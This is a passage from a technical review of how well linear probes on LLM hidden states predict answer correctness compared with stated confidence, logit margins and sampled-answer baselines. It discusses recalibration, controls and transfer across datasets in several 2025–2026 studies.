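Chance is 10%, so word counts account for 83% of the probe's lead over chance. Reporting only the first and last rows would give a very different impression.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts short strings of characters instead of whole words, which also captures spelling and word endings. It adds a control that compresses each hidden state to 64 numbers with a random matrix and compares the result with the full vector.

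**Visible answer.** Subhnil and colleagues built a strong control from eleven features of the reasoning, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the answer appears, and the number and length of sentences. A classifier made of many small decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion one. The probe reached 0.81 for both. They had decided beforehand to credit the hidden states only if the probe led by at least 0.05, so it failed their test, even though its lead was statistically clear. Logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse than the trees, so the control Xi and colleagues used, a logistic regression on output features, may also be weaker than it could be.

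Adding the probe's score to the eleven text features raised AUROC. This is the most direct test of whether hidden states add information, because the probe doesn't have to outperform those features on its own.

Prompt length deserves a separate check because it can predict correctness on its own, with an AUROC of 0.657 in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. The study also predicted each entry of the hidden state from length and trained a probe on the residuals. This removes only the part of the signal that is linear in length, so a probe could still detect that very short and very long prompts are both hard.

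If a probe reads states from different points in the reasoning, position can mislead it in the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only the success rate at each position, so the real probe's advantage over it measures how much the real probe predicts beyond that rate.

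**External text encoder.** In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own hidden states predict its correctness better than another model's do. For each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they trained probes on representations of the question from the model itself, from each of the other two, and from an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search. The labels always came from the model whose correctness they were predicting.

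On the full test sets, the model's own states had no consistent advantage. One reason is that the models succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe that detects whether Gemma knows a fact is usually right about Llama too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested on the questions where one model succeeded and another failed. On these, the model's own states led by about 5% on factual questions for all three models, but had no lead on mathematics.

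This test favours the model's own states because it uses only questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. On these questions, a sign that Gemma knows the answer is a sign that Llama doesn't, so the shared signal that helped Gemma's probe predict Llama's correctness on ordinary questions now makes its predictions worse. The lead on factual questions shows that a model's hidden states contain information specific to that model, but not that a user would gain 5% in practice. The absence of a lead on mathematics is more convincing, because the test favoured the model's own states there too.

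**Logit margin.** The last hidden state determines the logits, so a late-layer probe may only be measuring how strongly the model preferred the token it chose. The margin between two answer letters is the difference between their logits. This is a weighted sum of the entries of the last hidden state, so a linear probe can learn it exactly. The margin needs no training beyond Platt scaling, and anyone with access to log-probabilities can compute it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues do not include this baseline. They apply temperature scaling to the model's judgement of its own answer, not to the logits of the letter it chose.

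### The same labels and the same recalibration

With 10,000 labelled answers, a reasonable plan is:

| Answers | Use |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | Train the probe, the output-feature classifier, Calibration-Tuning and any other trained method |
| 1,000 | Choose layers, penalties, prompts and length of training for every method |
| 1,000 | Fit Platt scaling for every method, including stated confidence and the logit margin |

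With fewer labels, a researcher can use cross-validation instead of setting some aside for recalibration. The researcher divides the questions into ten parts, trains a probe on nine and scores the answers in the tenth, and repeats this until every answer has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on its question. The researcher can then fit Platt scaling to all of these scores.

The answers used for recalibration need to be correct as often as the answers the score will be used on. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' multiple-choice data, Llama-3.1-8B is right on 67.8% of the training questions but 84.4% of the validation questions. They did not recalibrate on the validation questions, but doing so would have made the scores overstate accuracy on the training questions by about 17 percentage points if the raw scores were similar on both sets.

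A fair comparison also tunes each method equally. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave every trained method the same data, learning rate and 10,000 training steps, but they searched for the best network design only for CCPS and kept the published designs for the others. At 32 answers per step, 10,000 steps is about 17 passes over their 18,650 training answers. That may be too many for SAPLMA, which has over a hundred times as many weights as CCPS. Choosing the training length separately for each method would have been fairer.

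Refitting on smaller samples shows whether more labels would help. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the probe's accuracy was 58.7% with 800 training examples, 63.2% with 2,400 and 63.6% with 3,200, so it had nearly levelled off. If a probe is still improving at the largest sample while the output-feature classifier has stopped, the comparison depends on the number of labels, and the paper should show both learning curves.

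### What each method costs

The number of trained weights below is for Llama-3.1-8B, from Khanmohammadi and colleagues where they report it.

| Method | Trained weights | Labels | Extra computation per answer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | About 4,100 | Right or wrong | Almost none | Hidden states at one token |
| SAPLMA | 1.1 million | Right or wrong | Almost none | Hidden states at one token |
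| Covariance pooling | About 530,000 | Right or wrong | Small | Hidden states at all tokens |
| LitCab | 525 million | A correct answer and several wrong ones per question | A second output layer for each token | Final hidden states and logits |
| Calibration-Tuning | About 4 million | Right or wrong | A pass over the question, answer and judging prompt | Fine-tuning |
| Whole-model estimator | All 8 billion | Right or wrong | A full pass through a second model | Fine-tuning, and memory for two models |
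| CCPS | 9,542 for multiple choice, about 22,000 for longer answers | Right or wrong | A gradient and five passes through the output layer for each token | Final hidden states and the output layer |

The "almost none" for probes applies only if the system saves the hidden state while the model generates its answer. If the serving software can't do this, every probe needs another pass over the text. That pass is still much faster than sampling ten answers, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once.

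The methods differ more in training compute. A researcher can fit a linear probe in minutes on an ordinary computer once the hidden states are saved, whereas Calibration-Tuning reportedly took about four GPU-days on an older NVIDIA V100. For a first comparison, a linear probe with all six controls is more informative than several complicated methods without them.

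## Results on the dataset a score was fitted to

When researchers fit and test every score on the same kind of question, recalibration removes most of the calibration advantage that probes have over scores from the model's outputs. Probes usually still separate correct from incorrect answers better, but how much better depends on which output score they are compared with.

### Probes on familiar questions

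A reasoning model often reaches several intermediate answers before its final one. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer is correct. The researchers split the reasoning into pieces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract and grade the answer in each piece. They gave the probe the last-layer hidden state from the end of the piece. The probe was a small neural network, although the search over settings often reduced it to a linear one. The researchers tested six open models on GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

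The paper summarises its in-domain results as an ECE below 0.1 and an AUROC above 0.7. ECE is below 0.10 in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. Four of the six exceptions are on AIME, where ECE reaches 0.14, but the test set is very small. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it has 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems. Even a perfectly calibrated score spread over ten bins would have an expected ECE of about 0.10 on 104 independent answers.

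The exception to the AUROC claim matters more, because the probe added little to the base rate despite its good calibration. On KnowLogic, the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an ECE of 0.07 but an AUROC of only 0.67. About 44% of the intermediate answers were correct, so giving every answer that same confidence would produce a Brier score of 0.247. The probe's Brier score was 0.23, a skill of about 0.07.

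Zhang and colleagues' main experiments include no confidence score from the models' outputs. The results show that hidden states predict correctness, but not that they do so better than stated confidence or token probability. Their early-stopping test also lacks a comparison with an output-based score. Stopping R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH once the probe's score passed 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. They compared this with stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers. Stopping when the same answer has come up twice would be a stronger baseline, and it needs no hidden states.

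Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, did compare probes with stated confidence, using five open models and nine datasets. Each linear probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt that asks for a confidence, just before the model writes its number. These are the averages for confidence requested after the answer:

| Questions | Stated confidence: ECE | Change with the probe | Stated confidence: AUROC | Change with the probe |
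|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.27 | −0.17 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| Logic | 0.35 | −0.18 | 0.59 | +0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.62 | +0.07 |

The probe cut ECE by half or more on factual recall and logic, and by about a fifth on mathematics. When Kale asked for the confidence before the answer, the probe was better by only 0.01 on mathematics.

We can learn little about hidden states from these ECE differences, because the probe was trained on labelled answers while the stated scores were not recalibrated. Kale used a program that took the first percentage in the reply and divided it by 100. The comparison also lacks a token-probability baseline.

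The raw scores looked even worse because Kale selected test questions so that neither correct nor incorrect answers exceeded 65% of a dataset. Suppose a model is right on 90% of a dataset and always states 95% confidence. Its ECE is 0.05 on the full dataset but 0.30 on a subset where 65% of its answers are correct. A probe trained on that subset learns the 65% base rate. Removing correct answers at random doesn't change how correct answers rank against incorrect ones on average, so AUROC is unaffected and the leads of 0.07 to 0.15 in AUROC are the more reliable part of the result.

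Kale probably hurt the probes' results by selecting each probe's layer by its ECE on at most 108 validation answers. ECE is unreliable on so few answers, so the choice of layer depended partly on chance.

Kale's main proposal is a score that doesn't need the finished answer. A probe on the hidden states after the answer (the post-answer probe) scores every training question. A ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large weights) is then trained to predict those scores from the hidden states before the answer. On factual recall, the regression's AUROC was 0.731, compared with 0.696 for a probe trained directly on the earlier states and 0.756 for the post-answer probe. The post-answer probe's scores are probably easier to learn from than right-or-wrong labels because they vary less by chance. Kale reports that 25 training examples were enough for the regression to beat a direct probe,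 but the post-answer probe had used the full training set, so the whole method needed many more labels.

### What Platt scaling removes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* gives the recalibrated figures that Kale's comparison lacks. It reports six scores for the answers of Qwen3.5-9B:

| Score | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt-scaled | Brier, raw | Brier, Platt-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
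| Entropy of the sampled answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| "Computed confidence" | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

The raw figure for entropy is not a fair baseline. Entropy is high when the sampled answers disagree, so using it directly as a confidence score presumably ranks the answers backwards. Platt scaling can correct that with a negative slope.

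Among the other scores, the raw probes clearly lead in Brier score, but recalibration removes most of that lead. The linear probe's lead over stated confidence falls from 0.037 to 0.014, and its lead over computed confidence, another score built from the outputs, falls from 0.057 to 0.003. A lead of 0.003 is too small to support a choice between methods, since it is less than the 0.008 difference between answer frequency and entropy, which both summarize the same kind of sampling.

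The linear probe may have more to gain from a better mapping of its scores to probabilities. The reliability term of the Brier score is at least the square of ECE, so with an ECE of 0.072, miscalibration accounts for at least 0.005 of the probe's Brier score of 0.184, unless part of that ECE is due to chance. Fitting isotonic regression instead would test whether Platt's curve has the wrong shape for this probe. If it removed all 0.005, the probe's lead over computed confidence would be about 0.008.

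The low ECEs in the third column may also be misleading, because pooling datasets can hide miscalibration. On three models accessed through commercial interfaces, a mapping fitted to all the training data reduced the pooled ECE of output scores to 0.04–0.09, but the ECE within each dataset stayed at 0.14–0.18. A user who asks only one kind of question would see the larger error. Xi and colleagues found a near-tie in ECE on TriviaQA alone, which is firmer evidence than a pooled result, and Ghosh and colleagues found something similar on matched questions.

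### Sampled answers and outside readers

A probe that ranks answers better than stated confidence may still do no better than other methods that use only text. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* compared answer frequency over five samples with a stronger internal-state method, a copy of Qwen3.5-9B with LoRA weights and an added output that predicts whether an answer is correct, trained on only 348 answers. The trained copy's AUROC, averaged within datasets, was 0.728, against 0.698 for answer frequency. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.031 to 0.091, so the comparison does not show that either ranks answers better. The trained copy needs about a fifth of the computation that answer frequency does.

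The trained copy did better than answer frequency where the model repeats its mistakes. On SHADE-Arena, a test of spotting sabotage by AI agents, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same verdict all five times on 62% of the items, so answer frequency could not rank those verdicts. Answer frequency had an AUROC of 0.560, and the trained copy had 0.665. Neither method was close to the limit. Predicting whether one answer was correct from the correctness of four other answers to the same question gave an average AUROC of 0.860 over the datasets, so most of the variation in correctness comes from the question and is in principle predictable.

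Much of the trained copy's signal may come from the visible reasoning, which another model could read without access to Qwen's hidden states. The copy's AUROC fell by 0.140 when the researchers removed the reasoning from its input.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were correct. When the models could see the answers, Qwen was better at predicting both its own results and Llama's. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%. When the models could see only the questions, they did about equally well. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

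The question-only accuracies are weak evidence that a model has no special access to its own chances of being right. Llama is right about 78% of the time, so a predictor that always expected success would be as accurate as either model. AUROC would be a better test. The experiment also fine-tunes whole models, which process the question and answer inside a new prompt. A probe uses the hidden states that produced the answer, and these may hold information that is lost when a model processes the text again. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes and found that a model's own states had a small advantage on factual questions and none in mathematics.

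The experiment produced a baseline that most probe studies lack: a model that predicts correctness from text alone. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 graded MMLU answers from Llama-3.1-8B, predicted whether Llama's other answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.857 and an ECE of 0.017. Training on the answers of eight models raised the AUROC to 0.890. The eight-model version also predicted Qwen3-8B's own correctness better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835, but it had about eight times as many training examples, which may explain the lead.

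### One misplaced threshold

When answers are long, it is hard to separate information hidden in the model's internal state from clues visible in the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) avoids this problem by allowing only the answers YES and NO. The model reads a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and says whether the conclusion follows. The dataset has 600 examples, one for each combination of 30 logical structures and 20 topics. Each example appears once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differs by a single edit, usually a negation, which makes 1,200 trials.

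Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so it was right exactly half the time and its stated answers contain no information about validity. Villuri and colleagues then compared two scores that might contain this information: the logit margin between YES and NO, and a linear probe. They trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. They also chose the layer without using the test structure.

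| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, choosing the larger of the two logits | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Logit margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Lead of the probe | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy after fitting one threshold to the margin | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Most of what the probe found in the smallest model was therefore already in the model's output logits. The margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive in every trial, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Because the model chooses YES whenever the margin is positive, it answered YES in every trial, whether or not the conclusion was valid.

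For example, a valid conclusion might have a margin of 3.6 and an invalid one 2.3. The model answers YES to both, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.91. Subtracting the fitted threshold of about 2.93 leaves margins of 0.67 and −0.63, which give probabilities of 0.66 and 0.35. This threshold, fitted without the test structure, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Temperature scaling could not have done this because it never changes the sign of the margin. Researchers who recalibrated the baseline only by temperature would have credited the whole improvement to the probe.

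A researcher who knows that half the conclusions are valid can set the threshold without labels. Setting it at the median margin also gave 81.0% accuracy. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect as moving the threshold. The mean margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, accuracy rose to about 82%, and the order of the trials changed much less (rank correlation 0.79).

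Prompt wording also moved the threshold in other models. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the mean margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). The margin's AUROC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did.

The probe partly measures how plausible the conclusion sounds. A probe given the conclusion without its premises still reached an AUROC of 0.817, because a negated sentence often sounds odd by itself. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles exchanged, that control fell to 0.592 while the full probe reached 0.915, so the full probe must also use the premises. This information is not private to Qwen3-0.6B, since a probe on the hidden states of Phi-3.5-mini, a larger model from another family, reached 0.990 on the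 same trials. Qwen3-0.6B always answers YES here, so it is correct exactly when the conclusion is valid, and Phi-3.5-mini's states therefore predicted Qwen3-0.6B's errors better than its own states did.

### A diagnostic with three outcomes

Villuri and colleagues turn the comparison into a diagnostic for a model whose answers look like guesses. It requires the AUROC of the margin and the AUROC of a probe:

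| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | Fitting an offset, or changing the prompt |
| Signal missed by the output | Near 0.5 | High | Access to hidden states |
| No signal | Low | Low | Neither |

Qwen3-0.6B's problem on the logic task is mainly its threshold, although the probe's extra 0.076 shows that the output also misses some of the signal. To check that the diagnostic can return a negative result, Villuri and colleagues built a second task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a claim about its final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the claim alone doesn't reveal whether it is true, and a probe given only the claim had an AUROC of 0.500.

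On paths of four to six steps, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, both close to chance. On paths of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. That is the largest lead of any probe over the margin, and the closest the study comes to finding a signal in the model's internal state that is missing from its output. Qwen3-1.7B had a clearer threshold problem on the short paths. Its accuracy was 52.5% and its margin had an AUROC of 0.799, and fitting a threshold raised its accuracy to 70.9%.

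The table doesn't capture some failures. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" otherwise, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin was almost always higher when the conclusion didn't follow than when it did, so changing the threshold couldn't help. Platt scaling could help if the fit allowed a negative slope, because reversing the margin raises the AUROC to 0.97. When Qwen3-8B answered freely, its reply contained neither YES nor NO in 113 of the 1,200 trials, which lowered its accuracy to 84.8%. Reading the margin directly avoids those missing answers.

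The diagnostic also gives no cut-off for a "high" AUROC, and a low probe score rules out only a linear signal at the layers and tokens tested. The two AUROCs measure how well a score separates valid from invalid conclusions. This is the same as separating correct from incorrect answers only when the model always gives the same answer. Qwen3-4B is right in 93.2% of trials when it answers freely, so comparing confidence scores for it requires the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers, which is a harder task.

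The tasks are synthetic, in English and evenly split between valid and invalid, and no model has more than 8 billion parameters. The shrinking lead was observed across three sizes of one model family. It may reflect the larger models' near-perfect scores on this task as much as any general effect of scale, because a probe can barely improve on an AUROC of 0.98.

### Clues in the visible answer

Villuri and colleagues also tested the usual arrangement, in which the model writes the conclusion itself. They trained a classifier on ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness, and compared it with probes in transfer tests. With the most reliable labels, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Under a more lenient definition of correctness, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837. Adding the probe to the features didn't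 help. These models mostly failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which a simple classifier can detect from the text.

Even before the model had written anything, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, did better than every probe. These results show why a probe on written answers needs the visible-answer control, but they don't show that the hidden states lack further information.

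The labels were also unreliable. An automatic rule that looked for keywords from the reference conclusion marked 15.7% of the answers correct. Two strong language models, which agreed on 99–100% of cases, accepted only 5.5% under a strict standard, so at least about two-thirds of the answers that passed the keyword rule were wrong. A probe can predict the keyword label without any information about correctness, as with other labels that depend on an answer's length or format. On the keyword labels, the probe had an AUROC of 0.856 and the ten features 0.870.

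Detecting this false signal requires better labels. Holding out part of the data does not reveal it, because the same faulty rule also grades the test answers. The probe keeps its high AUROC in transfer tests for the same reason.

### How much discrimination is left

Recalibration cannot remove a probe's lead in AUROC, but a stronger baseline can. These are the in-domain leads of internal-state methods over different output-based scores:

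| Baseline | Comparison | Lead in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Xi and colleagues, TriviaQA | 0.12 |
| Stated confidence | Kale, after the answer | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Logit margin | Villuri and colleagues, logic task | 0.076 at 0.6B, 0.008 at 8B |
| Features of the visible reasoning | Subhnil and colleagues | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Frequency over five sampled answers | *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | 0.03, with an interval that includes zero |

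The rows come from different models and tasks, so they don't measure precisely how much each baseline reduces the lead of internal-state methods. But the largest leads are over stated confidence, which is coarse and often depends little on which answer the model gave. Someone who can get only text from a model probably loses useful information about which answers are wrong. Having log-probabilities reduces that loss, at least on tasks with a one-word answer, where the margin is easy to compute.

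A small lead in AUROC can still be useful when errors are rare. The probe's AUROC was only 0.010 higher than the margin's. Qwen3-4B made 82 errors in the 1,200 logic trials when it answered freely. The probe gave the right verdict on about 52 of those 82 trials and the wrong verdict on about 30 that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly. Using the probe's verdicts instead would therefore reduce the errors to about 60, roughly a quarter fewer.

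## Results when the dataset changes

Stated confidence recalibrated on one dataset becomes badly overconfident on harder factual questions, while the confidence scores of a probe trained on the same dataset stay much closer to the model's actual accuracy. The probe's advantage is less reliable on other kinds of task, such as mathematics.

### What a change in accuracy does to a calibrated score

Suppose a score is calibrated on a dataset where the model is right 70% of the time, so 80% of the answers scored 0.80 are correct. The model then answers a harder dataset with an accuracy of 10%. If correct answers get the same spread of scores as before, and incorrect answers do too, only the mix of the two has changed. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that an answer is correct:

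new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Here b is the old accuracy and b′ the new one. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4, and 4 × (1/9) / (7/3) = 0.19, which is a probability of 0.16. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 answers to each dataset and a score with only two values:

| Accuracy of the model | Correct among answers scored 0.80 | Correct among answers scored 0.47 | ECE | AUROC |
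|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 560 of 700 (0.80) | 140 of 300 (0.47) | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 80 of 500 (0.16) | 20 of 500 (0.04) | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Recalibration on the first dataset can't prevent this error. A fixed mapping receives 0.80 in both cases and has to return the same number.

The average score does fall a little, from 0.70 to 0.63, because fewer answers are correct and correct answers tend to score higher. For any score that was calibrated on the first dataset, the average overconfidence on the second is

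mean score − b′ = (1 − S)(b − b′)

where S is the Brier skill on the first dataset. In the example S is 0.11, and 0.89 × 0.60 = 0.53. The formula works because, for a calibrated score, S equals the difference between the mean score of correct answers and the mean score of incorrect ones. When accuracy falls by 10 points, the mean score therefore falls by only 10 × S points. A constant score doesn't move at all, and a perfect one follows accuracy exactly, so good discrimination gives some protection against a change in base rate.

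A score's average overconfidence can be lower than the formula's value only if the scores within each group are also lower on harder questions. For example, a wrong answer about an obscure village might get 0.1, while a wrong answer about a film star gets 0.5. ECE is never smaller than the average overconfidence, so a score whose ECE is well below the formula's value must be adjusting for difficulty in this way.

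### From TriviaQA to harder factual questions

Xi and colleagues fitted every score on TriviaQA and then applied it unchanged to 1,000 questions from each of three other datasets, with ten answers per question. These are the ECEs for Qwen3-14B:

| Score | EntityQuestions | NQ-open | SimpleQA-Verified | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.436 | 0.661 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
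| Stated confidence, isotonic | 0.267 | 0.245 | 0.310 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Stated confidence, Platt | 0.285 | 0.250 | 0.348 | 0.294 | 0.715 |
| Classifier on output features | 0.340 | 0.251 | 0.405 | 0.332 | 0.697 |
| Linear probe | 0.022 | 0.074 | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

In a separate evaluation, the same probe had ECEs of 0.014, 0.078 and 0.075 on the three datasets, so differences of about 0.01 between runs mean little.

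Recalibration on TriviaQA still halves the error of stated confidence on the new datasets, but leaves it far too high to use as a probability. Comparing the results with the base-rate formula shows how the probe differs:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Isotonic: formula | Isotonic: ECE | Probe: formula | Probe: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
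| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The formula's values use the TriviaQA Brier skills, about 0.34 for the isotonic scores and 0.60 for the probe. These values are approximate for stated confidence, which is missing for some answers. Even so, the isotonic scores are about as wrong as a change in base rate would make them. The probe has an advantage because it separates right from wrong answers better, but it also does much better than the formula predicts.

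Raw stated confidence averages about 0.90 on TriviaQA and near 0.73 on SimpleQA-Verified. The second figure is the accuracy plus the remaining overconfidence, and the true average can be no lower. The probe's average falls from about 0.73 on TriviaQA to no more than 0.16 on SimpleQA-Verified. A plausible reason for this drop is that Qwen3-14B's hidden state differs between recalling a fact and guessing, and that this difference is similar across sets of factual questions.

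The labels alone don't explain the probe's transfer, because the classifier on output features was also trained on graded TriviaQA answers. That classifier had a better AUROC than stated confidence on TriviaQA (0.858 against 0.825) but a slightly worse one on the new datasets, so what it learned about hesitations and the length of the reasoning was partly specific to TriviaQA. However, its input doesn't include the question. Xi and colleagues did not test a bag-of-words classifier or a probe on another model's hidden states, either of which might also give lower scores to questions about obscure subjects. They also did not recalibrate token probability, so its average ECE of 0.695 is little evidence of how well a recalibrated version would transfer.

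Results were similar for the second model, Ministral-3-8B. Its average ECE on the new datasets was 0.316 for isotonic stated confidence, 0.329 for the output features and 0.100 for the probe. The probe's layer had been chosen partly on two of these datasets.

Layer choice turns out not to decide the comparison. These are the ECEs on each new dataset with the worst of the 40 probe settings that did almost equally well on TriviaQA validation questions:

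| Dataset | Qwen3-14B: worst probe | Isotonic | Ministral-3-8B: worst probe | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 0.079 | 0.267 | 0.093 | 0.320 |
| NQ-open | 0.164 | 0.245 | 0.163 | 0.225 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.132 | 0.310 | 0.217 | 0.403 |

An unlucky choice would have made the probe two or three times worse, but it would still have beaten recalibrated stated confidence on every dataset.

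On a very hard dataset, even a low ECE can be a large error relative to the model's accuracy. On SimpleQA-Verified, the probe's average score may be more than twice Qwen3-14B's accuracy. Its Brier score there is 0.089, worse than the 0.062 from giving every answer the same score, equal to the accuracy. The probe does better than this constant score on EntityQuestions and NQ-open, with Brier skills of 0.44 and 0.27, but the isotonic scores do worse than the constant on all three datasets. A user would need some graded answers from the new dataset to know the right constant, and could use the same answers to shift the probe's log-odds to match the accuracy there.

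### What the probe learned

The probe mostly separates questions the model can answer from those it can't, especially on new datasets. Its AUROC for ranking answers to the same question was 0.743 on TriviaQA, 0.700 on EntityQuestions, 0.587 on NQ-open and 0.561 on SimpleQA-Verified (lower end of the interval 0.511). Over all four datasets, answer frequency ranked such answers about equally well.

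A probe score like this helps little in choosing between answers to the same question. Xi and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question and kept the one with the highest probe score. On NQ-open, 45.8% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 49.2% for a majority vote. On SimpleQA-Verified, at least one of the 32 answers was correct for 24.6% of questions, but the highest-scoring answer was correct for only 7.4%.

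The probe also fails on confident misconceptions. In a separate experiment with a new probe trained on MMLU answers, Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer to some MMLU questions regardless of the order of the options. The probe gave these answers an average score of 0.67, although only about 4% of the responses to those questions were correct. Stated confidence was worse, at 0.89. If false beliefs look the same as true ones in the hidden state, a probe cannot tell them apart. Calibration could therefore be much worse on a dataset of common misconceptions than on one of obscure facts, even at the same accuracy.

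### Multiple choice and mathematics

Qwen3-14B's accuracy was similar on MMLU (83.7%) and on the knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro (80.6%), which have ten options instead of four. The MMLU probe's AUROC fell only from 0.857 on MMLU to 0.828 on MMLU-Pro, but its ECE rose from 0.030 to 0.089. The base-rate formula accounts for an average overconfidence of about 0.02, so most of the rise in ECE must have another cause, perhaps the longer list of options.

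Raw stated confidence had a higher ECE on MMLU-Pro, 0.127, but Xi and colleagues don't report a recalibrated figure. Accuracy fell by only three points, so under the formula, recalibrated stated confidence would be overconfident by at most 0.03. It might therefore match or beat the probe on calibration here, though not on ranking.

Mathematics is a harder test for a probe trained on trivia. On MATH-500, with no further fitting, the results for Qwen3-14B were:

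| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stated confidence | 0.045 | 0.638 | 0.052 |
| TriviaQA probe | 0.398 | 0.864 | 0.236 |

Qwen3-14B got 94.4% of these answers right, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.944 would produce a Brier score of 0.053. Stated confidence does no better than that constant. It looks calibrated because it is nearly always high and the answers are nearly always correct.

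The probe's scores are far too low, even though it ranks the answers much better. Accuracy is 21 points higher than on TriviaQA, but the formula predicts that this rise would cause underconfidence of only 0.09, so the change of subject must also have shifted the scores. The probe's weights still point in a useful direction, but its offset is wrong for hidden states that follow a mathematical argument. Platt scaling could correct the offset using some graded mathematics answers, though 200 of them would contain only about 11 errors. Both rows cover only the 70% of answers with a readable stated confidence, and the other 30% may be different.

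### Teaching a model to state the probe's score

A probe can be used during training to improve a model's stated confidence, and is then not needed when the model is used. Xi and colleagues had each reasoning model answer TriviaQA training questions 20 times and scored the answers with a probe. They replaced the stated confidence in each response, including wherever it appeared in the reasoning, with the probe's score. Another model then rejected responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number, and they fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

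The fine-tuned model writes its own answers, with an accuracy close to the original's. These are the averages for Qwen3-14B over the three new factual datasets, by the number used as the training target:

| Training target | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original stated confidence | 0.522 | 0.723 | 0.446 |
| Answer frequency | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| Share of sampled answers that are correct | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
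| Probe score of the answer | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Mean probe score over the question's 20 answers | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

The model trained on mean probe scores is much better calibrated than recalibrated stated confidence (0.274), but less well calibrated than the probe itself (0.062). Training on the mean works slightly better than training on the individual answer's score, as one would expect if the probe mainly measures whether the model can answer the question.

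Surprisingly, the share of correct answers does worse as a target than the mean probe score, even though it is more accurate. With ten samples, its typical error against a question's true accuracy is 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the probe score. To find out why, Xi and colleagues swapped the two labels' values but kept each label's ranking of the training answers. The ranking accounted for most of the difference, since ECE on the new datasets was 0.145 with the probe's ranking and the other label's values, compared with 0.233 with the probe's values and the other label's ranking.

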